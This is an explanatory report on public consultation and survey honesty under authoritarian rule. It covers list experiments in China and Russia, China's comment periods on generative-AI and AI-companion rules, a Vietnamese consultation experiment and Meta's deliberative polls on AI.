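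The prospect of an election did not make Orbán's consultations more honest, and probably made them less honest. Officials in Wenling and Moscow wanted consultations to keep people calm, but Orbán needed his supporters to turn out to vote, and a questionnaire about a frightening enemy was a good way to rouse them at public expense. He won three more elections while using these questionnaires. Swissinfo's *How direct democracy became part of Orbán's 'illiberal' toolkit in Hungary* (2026) found voters more interested in education, healthcare and infrastructure, so his defeat was not clearly a judgement on the consultations.

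### Consultation under the new government

Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader and now prime minister, has promised a referendum on Ukraine's EU membership once the accession talks are complete. Unlike Voks 2025, it would need a majority of the electorate to take part, and voters could read the accession terms before voting.

For other subjects, Tisza has an online platform called Közhang ("public voice"). 444's *A Tisza mindenkit meg akar hallgatni* (2026) explains that the platform collects people's opinions and uses AI to sort them, but gives participants no power to decide. Participants still select themselves. Sorting by AI gives the organiser another way to influence the result, because whoever sets the categories affects which opinions look common.

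Tisza also plans an institute for public participation, which would hold local forums and do research for five years from January 2027. Ancsy (2026) reports in *Tisza* that the institute is meant to be politically neutral and to publish an annual report on its work. Parliament would elect its director, so Tisza, with its two-thirds majority, could choose one without any other party's support. The public had six days in November to comment on the plan.

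A harder test began on 4 December, when the government opened a public debate on a draft law setting out how Hungary will write its next constitution, according to Webrádió's *Magyar Péter* (2026). In 2011 Orbán held a consultation on the constitution but never put the text to a referendum. Tisza has enough votes to pass its draft unchanged, so a concession its leaders dislike would be good evidence that they had listened.

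## Whether people answer truthfully under authoritarian rule

Random sampling would have prevented the bias in Hungary's Voks 2025, but even a perfect sample gives misleading results if people do not say what they think. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents in the 2018 World Values Survey, a large international study, expressed "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in their national government.

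Some respondents may have praised a government they privately dislike, which is called preference falsification. Other critics may have avoided the question. Many people probably meant what they said, but had formed their opinions from government-censored news. A believable promise of anonymity may reassure people who are afraid to answer truthfully, but it doesn't give people the information that censorship kept from them.

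### How a list experiment hides an answer

A list experiment estimates support for the government without asking respondents to tell the interviewer what they think of it. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read either a few harmless statements or the same statements plus "I support the government". Everyone reports only how many of the statements they agree with. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 2.45, the extra 0.65 comes from the added statement, so about 65% support the government. If 90% say yes when asked directly, the 25-point gap is an estimate of preference falsification.

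A list experiment doesn't protect people who agree with every statement or with none, because the number they report reveals their answer on the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or reject them all.

List experiments are also much less precise than direct questions, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise to the answers. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 2,000 people has a margin of about 2 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculate in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match that precision.

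List experiments are imprecise, but they can still be the better choice if enough direct answers are false. According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, a list experiment with 2,000 people is typically closer to the truth when false answers shift the direct estimate by more than 3.9 percentage points. With 1,000 people, the threshold is 5.6 points. Across 21 experiments on support for authoritarian regimes, direct questions overstated support by an average of 14.2 points, so list experiments seem well worth using there. But the calculation assumes the lists add no bias of their own.

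### Why Chinese estimates run from 1 point to 35

Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters*, reviews a long dispute over how much Chinese respondents exaggerate. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) are among those who find a great deal of exaggeration. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. Support for the Chinese Communist Party was around 90% when they asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in list experiments. Asked directly, only 8% of people who would not protest gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

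The political scientist Wenfang Tang found a gap of only 4 points in face-to-face interviews with a national sample in 2012–13. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) found almost no gap among university students in Beijing.

| Study | Respondents | Statement | Direct | List | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | National sample | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
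| Chen and Yang, 2015 | Beijing students | "Completely" trusts the central government | 31% | 30% | 1 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Online panel | Trusts local government | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| Same | Same | Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| Same | Same | Supports ending the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Online panel | Supports Xi Jinping | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |
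| Same | Same | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers asked. In 2018 the gap was smallest for questions about local government, larger for the central government, and largest for the term limit, whose removal that March allowed Xi to stay in office indefinitely. People seem more careful the closer a question comes to the top of the state.

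The students' result also depends on the question's wording. Someone can say they do not "completely" trust the government without opposing it, and more than two thirds of the students openly said they did not. They were answering academics who had promised to erase the data if officials asked for it.

The results also depend on technique. Carter and her co-authors think Tang's experiment did too little to hide people's individual answers. One of his harmless statements was about going to a sports match every week, which an outsider could check, and interviewers elsewhere have watched respondents count items on their fingers. These flaws would make the gap between direct and indirect answers too small. But Tang also did his survey just as Xi was coming to power, and Nicholson and Huang suspect that people have become more guarded since then.

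Chance could account for much of the rest. The published intervals imply that the 14-point gap for the central government is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so it is compatible with Tang's 4 points, with the 25 to 30 points for Xi, and with no falsification. The 23-point gap for the term limit has a similar margin, and its interval only just excludes zero.

Truex concludes that surveys almost certainly overstate support for the Party, but that the Party still has broad support. That seems right, and the evidence does not allow a much more exact estimate. He points out that nobody has yet combined a good national sample with a sound method for sensitive questions.

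Fear does not explain all of the exaggeration. In the 2018 survey, trust in the central government was more inflated among people who generally adjust their behaviour to impress others, which suggests that some of them were being polite or conventional. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang's warning that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the standard answer. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer. In an earlier experiment, telling Chinese respondents that the Communist Party was connected with a survey did not make their answers more politically correct. Politeness and guessing at the standard answer would distort a company's consultation as well as a government's.

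### Russians who seemed to be hiding their views of Fidel Castro

Russia provides the best evidence that list experiments produce their own errors. In early 2015, interviewers asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, and included Vladimir Putin on half of the lists. His support was 86–88% when people were asked directly and 79–81% when estimated from the lists, a gap of about 7 points. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes that work and reports repeating it between 2020 and 2022, when the gap was usually much larger.

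The results could have meant that Russians had become more afraid, especially after the arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in January 2021. To check, the researchers ran placebo lists, which replaced Putin with people whom Russians can safely praise or criticise: the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate.

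| Person | Date | Direct | List | List minus direct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | −21 to −23 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | −12 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Putin, list of names | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
| Castro, list of names | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |
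| Putin, list of statements | June 2022 | 84% | 55% | −29 |
| Castro, list of statements | June 2022 | 54% | 23% | −31 |

Russians had no obvious reason to lie about Castro, so the method itself probably lowered the figures, an effect researchers call artificial deflation. It can happen when people undercount, and undercount more on longer lists. Suppose people accidentally leave out names they support, lowering the average count by 0.15 for each name on the list. The average is then 0.45 too low for a list of three names and 0.60 too low for a list of four. Subtracting the first average from the second makes support for the fourth person look 15 percentage points lower than it is.

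Careless answering alone does not explain the pattern. Random errors should push an estimate towards 50%, but the estimate for Grudinin fell from 30% to 18% with the lists.

Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's in June 2022 leaves 7 points with the list of names and −2 with the list of statements. Both results have wide margins of error. The subtraction also assumes that the method lowers measured support for both men equally, which Frye and colleagues warn may not be true. They still think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls showed than that Russians were also hiding their opinions of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin.

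By the same reasoning, if the lists understated Navalny's support by as much as Grudinin's, about 35% of Russians supported him in March 2021, not 22%. Preference falsification may therefore have been small for Putin but substantial for his best-known opponent. Openly supporting Navalny, who was in prison, was surely riskier than admitting doubts about Putin.

List experiments can still show change if their errors stay constant. Putin's support rose by 15 points between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that included Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The direct question and the list of Soviet and Russian leaders both showed this increase, so it was probably real.

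In *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) asked an online sample of 3,000 Russians about the invasion itself that spring. When asked directly, 68% said they supported the war, compared with 53% in a list experiment. Chance does not easily explain the 15-point gap, but it is about the size of the gap for Castro two months later. The comparison is imperfect because the Castro interviews were face to face, and a similar online experiment in Russia overstated Putin's popularity instead of understating it. Some Russians probably did hide their opposition to the war, but the experiment cannot show how many.

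The large Chinese gaps need the same placebo-list check, which might show that much of the 25-to-30-point gap for Xi has nothing to do with fear. The Russian results are a good reason not to treat 65–70% as his true support, though they do not prove this about the Chinese gap, since the surveys used different lists and the Chinese one was online.

### People who decline to answer

Refusing to answer also distorts a result, even if everyone who does answer is honest. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 support a policy and 40 oppose it. If 20 of the opponents say "don't know", measured support among those who give an opinion will be 75%.

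Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, used missing answers to compare countries. A high rate of "don't know" may only mean that people have not thought about the subject. Shen and Truex therefore subtracted the share who skipped safer questions, such as how satisfied they were with life, from the share who skipped questions about government, democracy and human rights. They applied this measure to World Values Survey data, including 59 national surveys from authoritarian countries.

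The average was 2.2 points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in democracies. Most authoritarian countries were within the normal range for democracies, but China was among the highest in all three of its most recent surveys. People also skipped more political questions where the ruler faced no electoral competition. This suggests that even unfair elections may make it easier to voice an opinion, or that governments that allow them are less frightening to begin with.

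Truex estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese people do not feel comfortable revealing their views of the regime. If all of them were critics and 90% of the rest truly supported the government, true support would be 81%. Nonresponse alone therefore cannot turn near-unanimous support into a minority, but it makes particular groups less visible. Women, older people, the less educated, people with rural household registration and those outside the Party are more likely not to answer. Among Chinese people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s, nonresponse is about as common as in rich democracies.

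Shen and Truex infer that if citizens of most authoritarian states were afraid, more of them would refuse political questions. That is reasonable where silence is safe. But where everyone knows the approved answer, "don't know" can look disloyal, and a frightened person may find it safer to praise the government. Refusal rates are therefore better at detecting caution than at ruling it out. The harshest regimes, such as North Korea, are also missing from the data because they do not allow such surveys.

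A neutral answer can serve the same purpose as silence. When Nicholson and Huang asked directly about the term limit, 464 of 1,602 people chose "neither support nor oppose". In the list experiment, only 44% of this group supported removing the limit. Many of them may therefore have been quiet opponents, but the margin of error is too wide to say whether most were.

Comparing Pew's question about AI with an equally unfamiliar but harmless one, such as one about new farming methods, would help show whether caution contributed to the missing Turkish answers.

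### Sincere views formed under censorship

Chen and Yang tested what happens when people can get around censorship. China blocks many foreign websites, including Google, the BBC and *The New York Times*, but software can bypass the block. In late 2015 the researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, 331 of whom already used such software. They randomly assigned the others to four groups:

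- 650 students received 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet, along with encouragement to read foreign news during the first four months.
- 313 received the access without the encouragement.
- 328 received the encouragement but no access.
- 185 received neither.

The encouragement began with newsletters about foreign news sites. After two months, it changed to short quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Students earned $2.50 for each quiz they got right.

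Giving students access to the software changed little on its own. Of the students who received only access, 55% activated the software, while 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated their account. Active users mostly used the software for services such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

The newsletters made hardly any difference to reading either, but the quizzes did. Students who had both access and encouragement kept reading after the payments stopped, and spent an average of 3.4 more minutes a week on the *Times* site than those with access alone. About 23% of them paid to renew their subscription when the free one ended.

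These few minutes changed the students' opinions. They knew more about censored events, expected weaker economic growth, trusted the government less and more often wanted to change China's institutions. More of them planned to study abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. When the researchers combined these measures into one ranking, the median student in this group rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

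Fear could also explain why students given only access avoided foreign news, especially since they knew the researchers were recording which foreign sites they visited. Chen and Yang doubt this, partly because 77% of the men and 62% of the women had used the software to view pornography at least once. That is weak evidence, since a student willing to be recorded viewing pornography may still be afraid to be seen reading about China's leaders. Stronger evidence against fear is that a small payment was enough to get students to start reading, and they continued without it.

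The participants were elite students, and about a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey, so the numbers may not apply to other Chinese people. The experiment also exposed them mainly to one newspaper. It shows that their views depended on what they read, but it doesn't show that the new views were more accurate on every point.

Censorship can affect even people who know about it. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a government sometimes represses its opponents in secret. Suppose activists organise in 30 years out of 100, and the government secretly represses them in 15 of those years. The public hears nothing in those 15 years or in the 70 years when nobody organised. Someone who knows these figures and hears no news should put the chance that activists organised at 15 in 85, or about 18%, down from 30%. That estimate is correct,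 but it makes silence reassuring even in the years when activists were secretly repressed. People who underestimate the secrecy will be even more reassured.

False answers can also change what other people sincerely think. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues told some Russians that Putin was less popular than they might have thought, and support for him fell in a list experiment as well as in direct questions. Some people therefore seem to have actually changed their minds about him. By the same logic, a published poll that exaggerates support for a leader may increase real support.

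A list experiment cannot detect any of this, because the respondents are telling the truth. Most of the Beijing students would not have looked for foreign news unprompted, so letting participants in a consultation look things up for themselves would not be enough. The briefing in a deliberative poll gives participants the information directly, but only if the organiser is free to include what the state censors.

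### Which questions about AI are likely to draw guarded answers

None of these experiments asked about AI, so what follows is inference. Blair and colleagues argue that a question distorts answers only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have in mind a person or organisation that might judge the answer, believe it could find the answer out, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Surveys about support for an authoritarian ruler plausibly meet all four conditions, but questions about AI vary a great deal in whether they do.

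| Question | Does the state have a known preference? | Likely cost of the wrong answer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot be formal or friendly? | Rarely | Almost none | Mostly candid answers |
| May a company keep users' conversations? | Sometimes, especially if it has ties to the state | Usually low | Fairly candid answers, with some politeness towards the organiser |
| Should a chatbot help users criticise the government? | Yes | Potentially high | Falsification and missing answers |
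| May the police use AI to track people? | Usually | Potentially high | The same, plus sincere approval from people who have never heard of abuses |

The company's identity matters in the second row. People may speak freely about a foreign company that their government also attacks, but more carefully about one owned by a relative of the ruler. The same four conditions apply to the proposals on AI agents that Saudis and Turks discussed for Meta. Most of those proposals concerned a company's products, not the state.

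People probably answer some questions about surveillance more truthfully than others. In China, people exaggerated their trust in local government less than their trust in the central government, though the difference was well within the margin of error. By analogy, they may answer more honestly about a city's traffic cameras than about a national system for finding dissidents. An organiser who asks only about "cameras for public safety" could get truthful answers without learning what people think of the use that worries them most.

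A direct question is almost certainly better than a list experiment for asking about a chatbot's tone, because falsification is unlikely to reach the roughly 4 points that would justify the loss of precision. For questions about criticism of the state, researchers could use both methods and add a placebo question, such as whether a chatbot should help users criticise a distant foreign government. If support were lower in the list experiment than in direct answers by the same amount for both questions, fear would probably not be the reason.

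Such a test would need a large sample. Blair and colleagues recommend giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to only one, which roughly halves the variance. With 2,000 people, that would reduce the margin of error from about 8 points to 6. The test could then detect a gap as large as the one for Xi Jinping, but not one as small as Tang's.

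## Comment periods on draft rules in China and Vietnam

On 11 April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI services and accepted public comments until 10 May. The draft included the values that the services' output had to reflect. It was about to become binding on companies offering such services to the mainland public, whereas Moscow's surveys asked residents in general terms what they wanted from AI.

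Comment periods also attract different people than local deliberations do. Zeguo's residents could rank building projects after a day of discussion, but writing a useful comment on a draft regulation requires reading legal text closely, which companies pay people to do.

### How China writes a rule on AI

The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the CAC has long experience of controlling online content but limited expertise in the technical and legal details of AI. It therefore relies on outsiders, consulting more than a hundred experts on some regulations and letting a few of them draft passages. Two earlier regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes, appear to have gone through these steps:

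1. A bureau of the CAC wrote a draft with the help of outside experts.
2. The CAC's other bureaus commented on it, followed by other ministries.
3. The CAC published the draft, and companies, scholars and ordinary citizens could comment.
4. The CAC revised the draft and sent it round the ministries again before publishing the final version.

Officials choose the problem and bargain over the solution before the public sees a draft. The ministries then see the revised text before it becomes final, but the public does not.

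Public anger can influence a rule without any formal comment. In 2020 a Chinese magazine described how delivery apps' algorithms set such tight deadlines that drivers ran red lights and some died. The article spread widely, and the regulation on recommendation algorithms came to include protections for these workers. Advisers who helped draft the regulation told a Carnegie Endowment researcher that the article and the outcry were the reason. But police often detained the leaders of drivers' strikes.

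### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC approved the final generative AI rules on 23 May and published them with six other agencies in July. They took effect on 15 August. The table compares four provisions in the draft, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

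| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content "shall be true and accurate" | Companies must take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment | Required for every public service before launch | Required only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling | Companies may not build profiles of users from what they type | No ban on profiling |
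| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service, with fines only where other laws provide for them |

The first change was nearly unavoidable because language models sometimes state falsehoods, so no company could have guaranteed that everything its chatbot wrote was true. The change made chatbots legally possible, which benefited both companies and users. Dropping the ban on profiling, by contrast, gave companies more freedom to exploit what users tell them.

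### Who asked for the changes

The best-documented request concerns security assessments. In June 2023, before the final text appeared, Sun and Zeng (2023) reported in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the assessments to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The final text included this limit. Industry representatives and lawyers had also objected publicly that nobody could guarantee the accuracy of training data taken from the open internet, and the CAC softened that requirement too.

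Sun and Zeng later compared the two texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They infer from public statements that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other technology companies, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry, were likely influences. They do not identify anyone who asked the CAC to drop the ban on profiling.

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), writing for the law firm Han Kun, say that the CAC substantially revised the rules in response to public feedback. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) instead links the looser rules to China's wish to compete for leadership in AI. The final text supports Bloomberg's explanation, since it adds articles on promoting innovation, and the ministries for science and industry were among the agencies that issued it with the CAC. The earlier regulation on recommendation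 algorithms similarly gained a clause against monopolies when the competition authority became a co-signatory.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A company's objection is more likely to succeed when a ministry already wants the industry to grow. But the CAC approved its text only thirteen days after comments closed, which suggests it had settled much of the content earlier or listened mainly to people it already knew.

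Only the officials who receive comments through the government's online platforms can read them, as the political scientist Jessica Teets explains in *Listening and Learning*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ordinary users wrote in large numbers to defend the ban on profiling or not at all. If the Cyberspace Administration of China published the comments with a reply to each main objection, researchers could see whose requests it had accepted or ignored.

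### The duty to uphold core socialist values

The April draft required generated content to reflect the "Socialist Core Values", while the July text requires companies to "uphold" them. The Communist Party's official list has twelve values, including democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. The Party decides what these words mean, though few people would object to the words themselves. The same clause forbids content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system.

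The CAC relaxed the technical requirements but kept this political one and in some respects extended it. The final clause covers the use of AI services as well as their provision, so Sun and Zeng read it as binding users too. It also adds a ban on content that endangers national interests or harms the nation's image, but drops the draft's vague reference to content that may upset "economic order or social order".

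The duty applies wherever public input could reach a model. A Chinese company could recruit a random sample of citizens to rate its chatbot's answers, but the instructions it gives them must comply with the rules. It could let the public write the chatbot's principles, but it must still stop the model from producing forbidden content and retrain it if necessary. Services that might influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

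Suppose a company asked a random sample of people how its chatbot should discuss whether China needs competing political parties, and most wanted to hear the arguments on both sides. The company would have to guess whether the regulator would treat such an answer as incitement, and would probably tell the chatbot to avoid the subject. If the same people wanted a warmer tone or clearer warnings about medical advice, the company could make those changes. Public input can therefore change much of how a Chinese model behaves, but it has little effect on answers that concern the Party's rule.

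China's rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company could train a separate, less restricted model for foreign users. If it sold the same model everywhere to save money, the restrictions would affect foreign users too.

Many Chinese people may sincerely approve of the clause, but the consultation could not show this, because anyone who objected had to say so to the agency that censors the internet.

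### The rules on AI companions

The CAC held a similar consultation on draft rules for AI systems that imitate human personalities. It accepted comments from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as an attempt to prevent addiction and other psychological harm, and so as a move beyond China's early focus on controlling content.

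ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, contains two predictions made before the final text appeared. They offer a rough test of what a comment period can change. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, expected AI companies to object collectively to the draft's burdens, and Ding singled out Article 15, which barred companies from training models on users' conversations without "separate consent", meaning that users would have to agree specifically to this use. Existing standards let companies use the conversations by default if users could switch this off within four clicks. Chen asked readers whether they would agree if their chatbot app asked them as soon as they opened it.

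Ding also predicted that the CAC would weaken a requirement for training data to reflect core socialist values, because it would be hard to enforce.

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) shows that companies now need separate consent to train on users' data only if it is sensitive personal information. Companies had probably objected to the draft's broader requirement, and the change gave them what they wanted. A company must still ask before training on a message about a user's illness, but this rule does not require it to ask before training on a complaint about a boring job.

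Ding was at least mostly wrong about the values clause. Training data must still comply with core socialist values, and a separate article forbids output that violates them. The CAC evidently did not consider difficulty of enforcement a good enough reason to drop the requirement. A vague rule that is hard to enforce consistently may even suit a regulator, which can choose when to apply it.

The rules' scope may also have narrowed after the draft. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) describes the draft as part of an effort to govern personalised assistants, interactive chatbots and companions. The final rules cover only services that provide continuing emotional interaction, and exempt work assistants, customer service and educational tools.

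The final rules still restrict the industry. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking. Companies can be fined up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

In both AI consultations, the values requirement survived, but a limit on what companies could do with users' data was weakened or removed. American research also finds that businesses' comments change regulations more often than other comments do, so this bias is not unique to authoritarian states. But Chinese users have much less leverage over the CAC than American privacy groups have over their regulator, because those groups can sue it or campaign against the politicians who appointed its leaders.

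### What advocates can do during a comment period

Some Chinese organisations use comment periods to press for change. Teets followed China's Charity Law, which controls how charities register and raise money, through its adoption in 2016 and its revision in 2023. Authoritarian governments normally keep advocates away from policymakers. But while a draft is open for comment, officials are asking for advice, so an organisation can contact them and hold meetings about the law without appearing to challenge the state.

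Teets distinguishes four channels that advocates use, usually all at once:

| Channel | Who can use it | Apparent influence |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation with officials | Only those whom officials invite | Highest |
| Conference that produces a joint report | A fairly wide range of organisations and experts | High |
| Online comment | Individuals, writing separately | Low, unless many people say the same thing |
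| Publicity in the media | Anyone with an audience | Low |

Smaller charities could take part in the consultation through conferences. One online meeting drew more than a hundred people, including officials, and its organisers sent the government a report combining the participants' suggestions. The China Foundation Development Forum, a well-connected group, later found two of its proposals almost word for word in the second draft. The revised law also let charities apply for permission to raise money from the public after one year instead of two, as experts had requested.

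The number of comments sometimes mattered too. Scandals over online crowdfunding for medical bills prompted many comments, and the law introduced checks on such appeals. One charity's representative thought these comments had made the draft "more conservative", which suggests that public input in an authoritarian state does not always favour looser control.

Teets's evidence that comment periods give advocates an opening is stronger than her evidence that the advocates changed the law. She compared how often terms such as "public fundraising" appeared in experts' reports and in successive drafts. But officials and experts may have been reacting to the same problems, and she could not measure what happened in private consultations. She also interviewed people at five organisations in Beijing and Shanghai, but people who spend months on advocacy may overestimate its effect.

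Not all of her interviewees were hopeful, which makes their accounts more credible. One said that officials reject any proposal that is "too advanced for the times", however many people support it and however respected its author. The drafts are consistent with this account. Officials kept returning to which level of government should supervise charities, although experts had barely mentioned it, and the experts eventually began to discuss it too.

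According to Teets, the Chinese government under Xi Jinping has kept and expanded online comments but prefers to hear from people separately, and discourages the conferences and publicity through which groups develop a common position. She argues that officials lose information this way, because people at the conferences learned from each other and revised what they wanted. The preference makes sense if the government is more worried about organised opposition than about badly drafted laws.

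### An experiment with 1,200 Vietnamese firms

In China, researchers can only compare drafts and ask participants what they think happened. In Vietnam, also a one-party state, Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig randomly chose which firms to consult on a draft regulation to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. A 2008 law requires Vietnamese ministries to post draft regulations for at least 60 days of public comment, but they often do not. For the experiment, described in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government.

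Between October 2014 and January 2015, the chamber's representatives visited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi, divided at random into three groups. About a year later, they returned with the final regulation and offered each firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert. The experts, who did not know which group a firm belonged to, recorded how many of the relevant clauses it complied with.

| Group | What firms received at the first visit | Firms at first visit | Firms at second visit | Remembered the draft | Average compliance |
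|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A video about the chamber's work on draft regulations | 388 | 265 | 20% | 36% |
| Information | The draft, a summary and a video explaining eleven clauses | 295 | 205 | 45% | 35% |
| Comment | The same information, and questions about each clause | 517 | 360 | 58% | 40% |

Firms that had been asked to comment were also 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to let the expert into the factory. Information alone had no such effect. Firms had a real choice, since 38% of those revisited refused, and letting the expert in carried some risk because they knew the chamber was close to the state.

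The compliance result depends partly on factory access, because Malesky and Taussig gave firms that refused entry a score of zero, while firms that allowed it averaged 61%. Raising access by 8 to 10 percentage points would therefore raise average compliance by about 5 or 6 points even if no factory became safer, and the estimated effect was 5.5 points. In their own check, the effect disappears if the firms that refused are assumed to be about as compliant as the others. They found a difference of similar size in districts where nearly every firm allowed entry, but with only 207 firms it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that consultation made firms more cooperative, but weaker evidence that it made workers safer.

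The firms' cooperation seems to have depended more on being asked to comment than on having something to say. Influence over the regulation does not explain it. Only 28% of the firms in the comment group offered anything specific enough for the ministry to use, and firms' comments contributed directly to three changes. When the researchers removed the firms that had made useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups, the estimated effects grew.

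### What the firms came to believe

To measure perceived legitimacy, the researchers asked managers whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4% in the comment group and from 52.4% to 69.2% among the other firms. Consultation added about 7 points to the rise of almost 17 points seen without it. Malesky and Taussig think the larger rise came from the chamber's visits, its video and the offer of free advice, which all the firms received. A general improvement in opinion that year could also have contributed, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no group without contact from the chamber.

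J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary from the research network that helped to fund the study, concludes that firms complied more because they saw the government as more legitimate. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers randomised only the invitation to comment, so something other than perceived legitimacy may explain the result. Managers who had spent longer talking to the chamber's staff may have found it harder to turn them away. Also, 42% of the comment group did not remember the draft a year later, which counts against the idea that feeling heard guided their behaviour.

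The experiment also shows how belief in legitimacy can change while the right to rule stays the same. Confidence rose more among the firms asked for their opinion than in the comparison group, though all the firms faced the same regulation from the same ministry, in a state whose rulers they could not vote out. Being asked gave a firm no power to make the ministry listen. If Vietnam's government lacked the right to impose the regulation on the comparison group, the questionnaire did not obviously give it that right over the other firms.

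The researchers avoided asking about the Communist Party's authority because they expected managers to hide any doubts. The results therefore do not show that consultation makes people accept one-party rule.

They also do not show how long the goodwill lasts. The firms in the comment group received a report that listed the changes to the draft and answered some of the comments, which is more than people who comment on a Chinese AI rule can expect. Even so, Malesky and Taussig warn that firms may stop believing they have influence if their comments so rarely change anything.

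## Meta's deliberative poll on AI agents in Saudi Arabia and Turkey

In October 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, held a deliberative poll on AI agents in Saudi Arabia and Turkey, as well as in India, Nigeria and South Africa. Meta was developing AI agents at the time. No other exercise comes as close to testing whether people without fair elections can deliberate about how AI should behave.

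### The forums since 2022

Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions". Meta has held six, including those before and after that announcement. The table gives Meta's published sample sizes. The hours come from *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) by Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who built the Stanford platform that hosts the discussions. The hours cover only the small groups, not the sessions with experts, and the averages include people who dropped out. The paper does not list the climate pilot.

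| Forum | Where | Sample | Hours scheduled | Average hours attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | – | – |
| Bullying in the metaverse, December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,488 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| AI chatbots, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| AI agents, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
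| AI agents, with other companies, November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | India, United States | 550 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The largest forum concerned the metaverse, Meta's name for virtual worlds that people can enter with a headset. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*, fourteen survey firms recruited a sample meant to represent the world's social media users. The main exception was China, where Meta has few users to consult because the country blocks Facebook and Instagram. Participants rated 56 proposals on bullying and harassment, mostly in private, members-only spaces.

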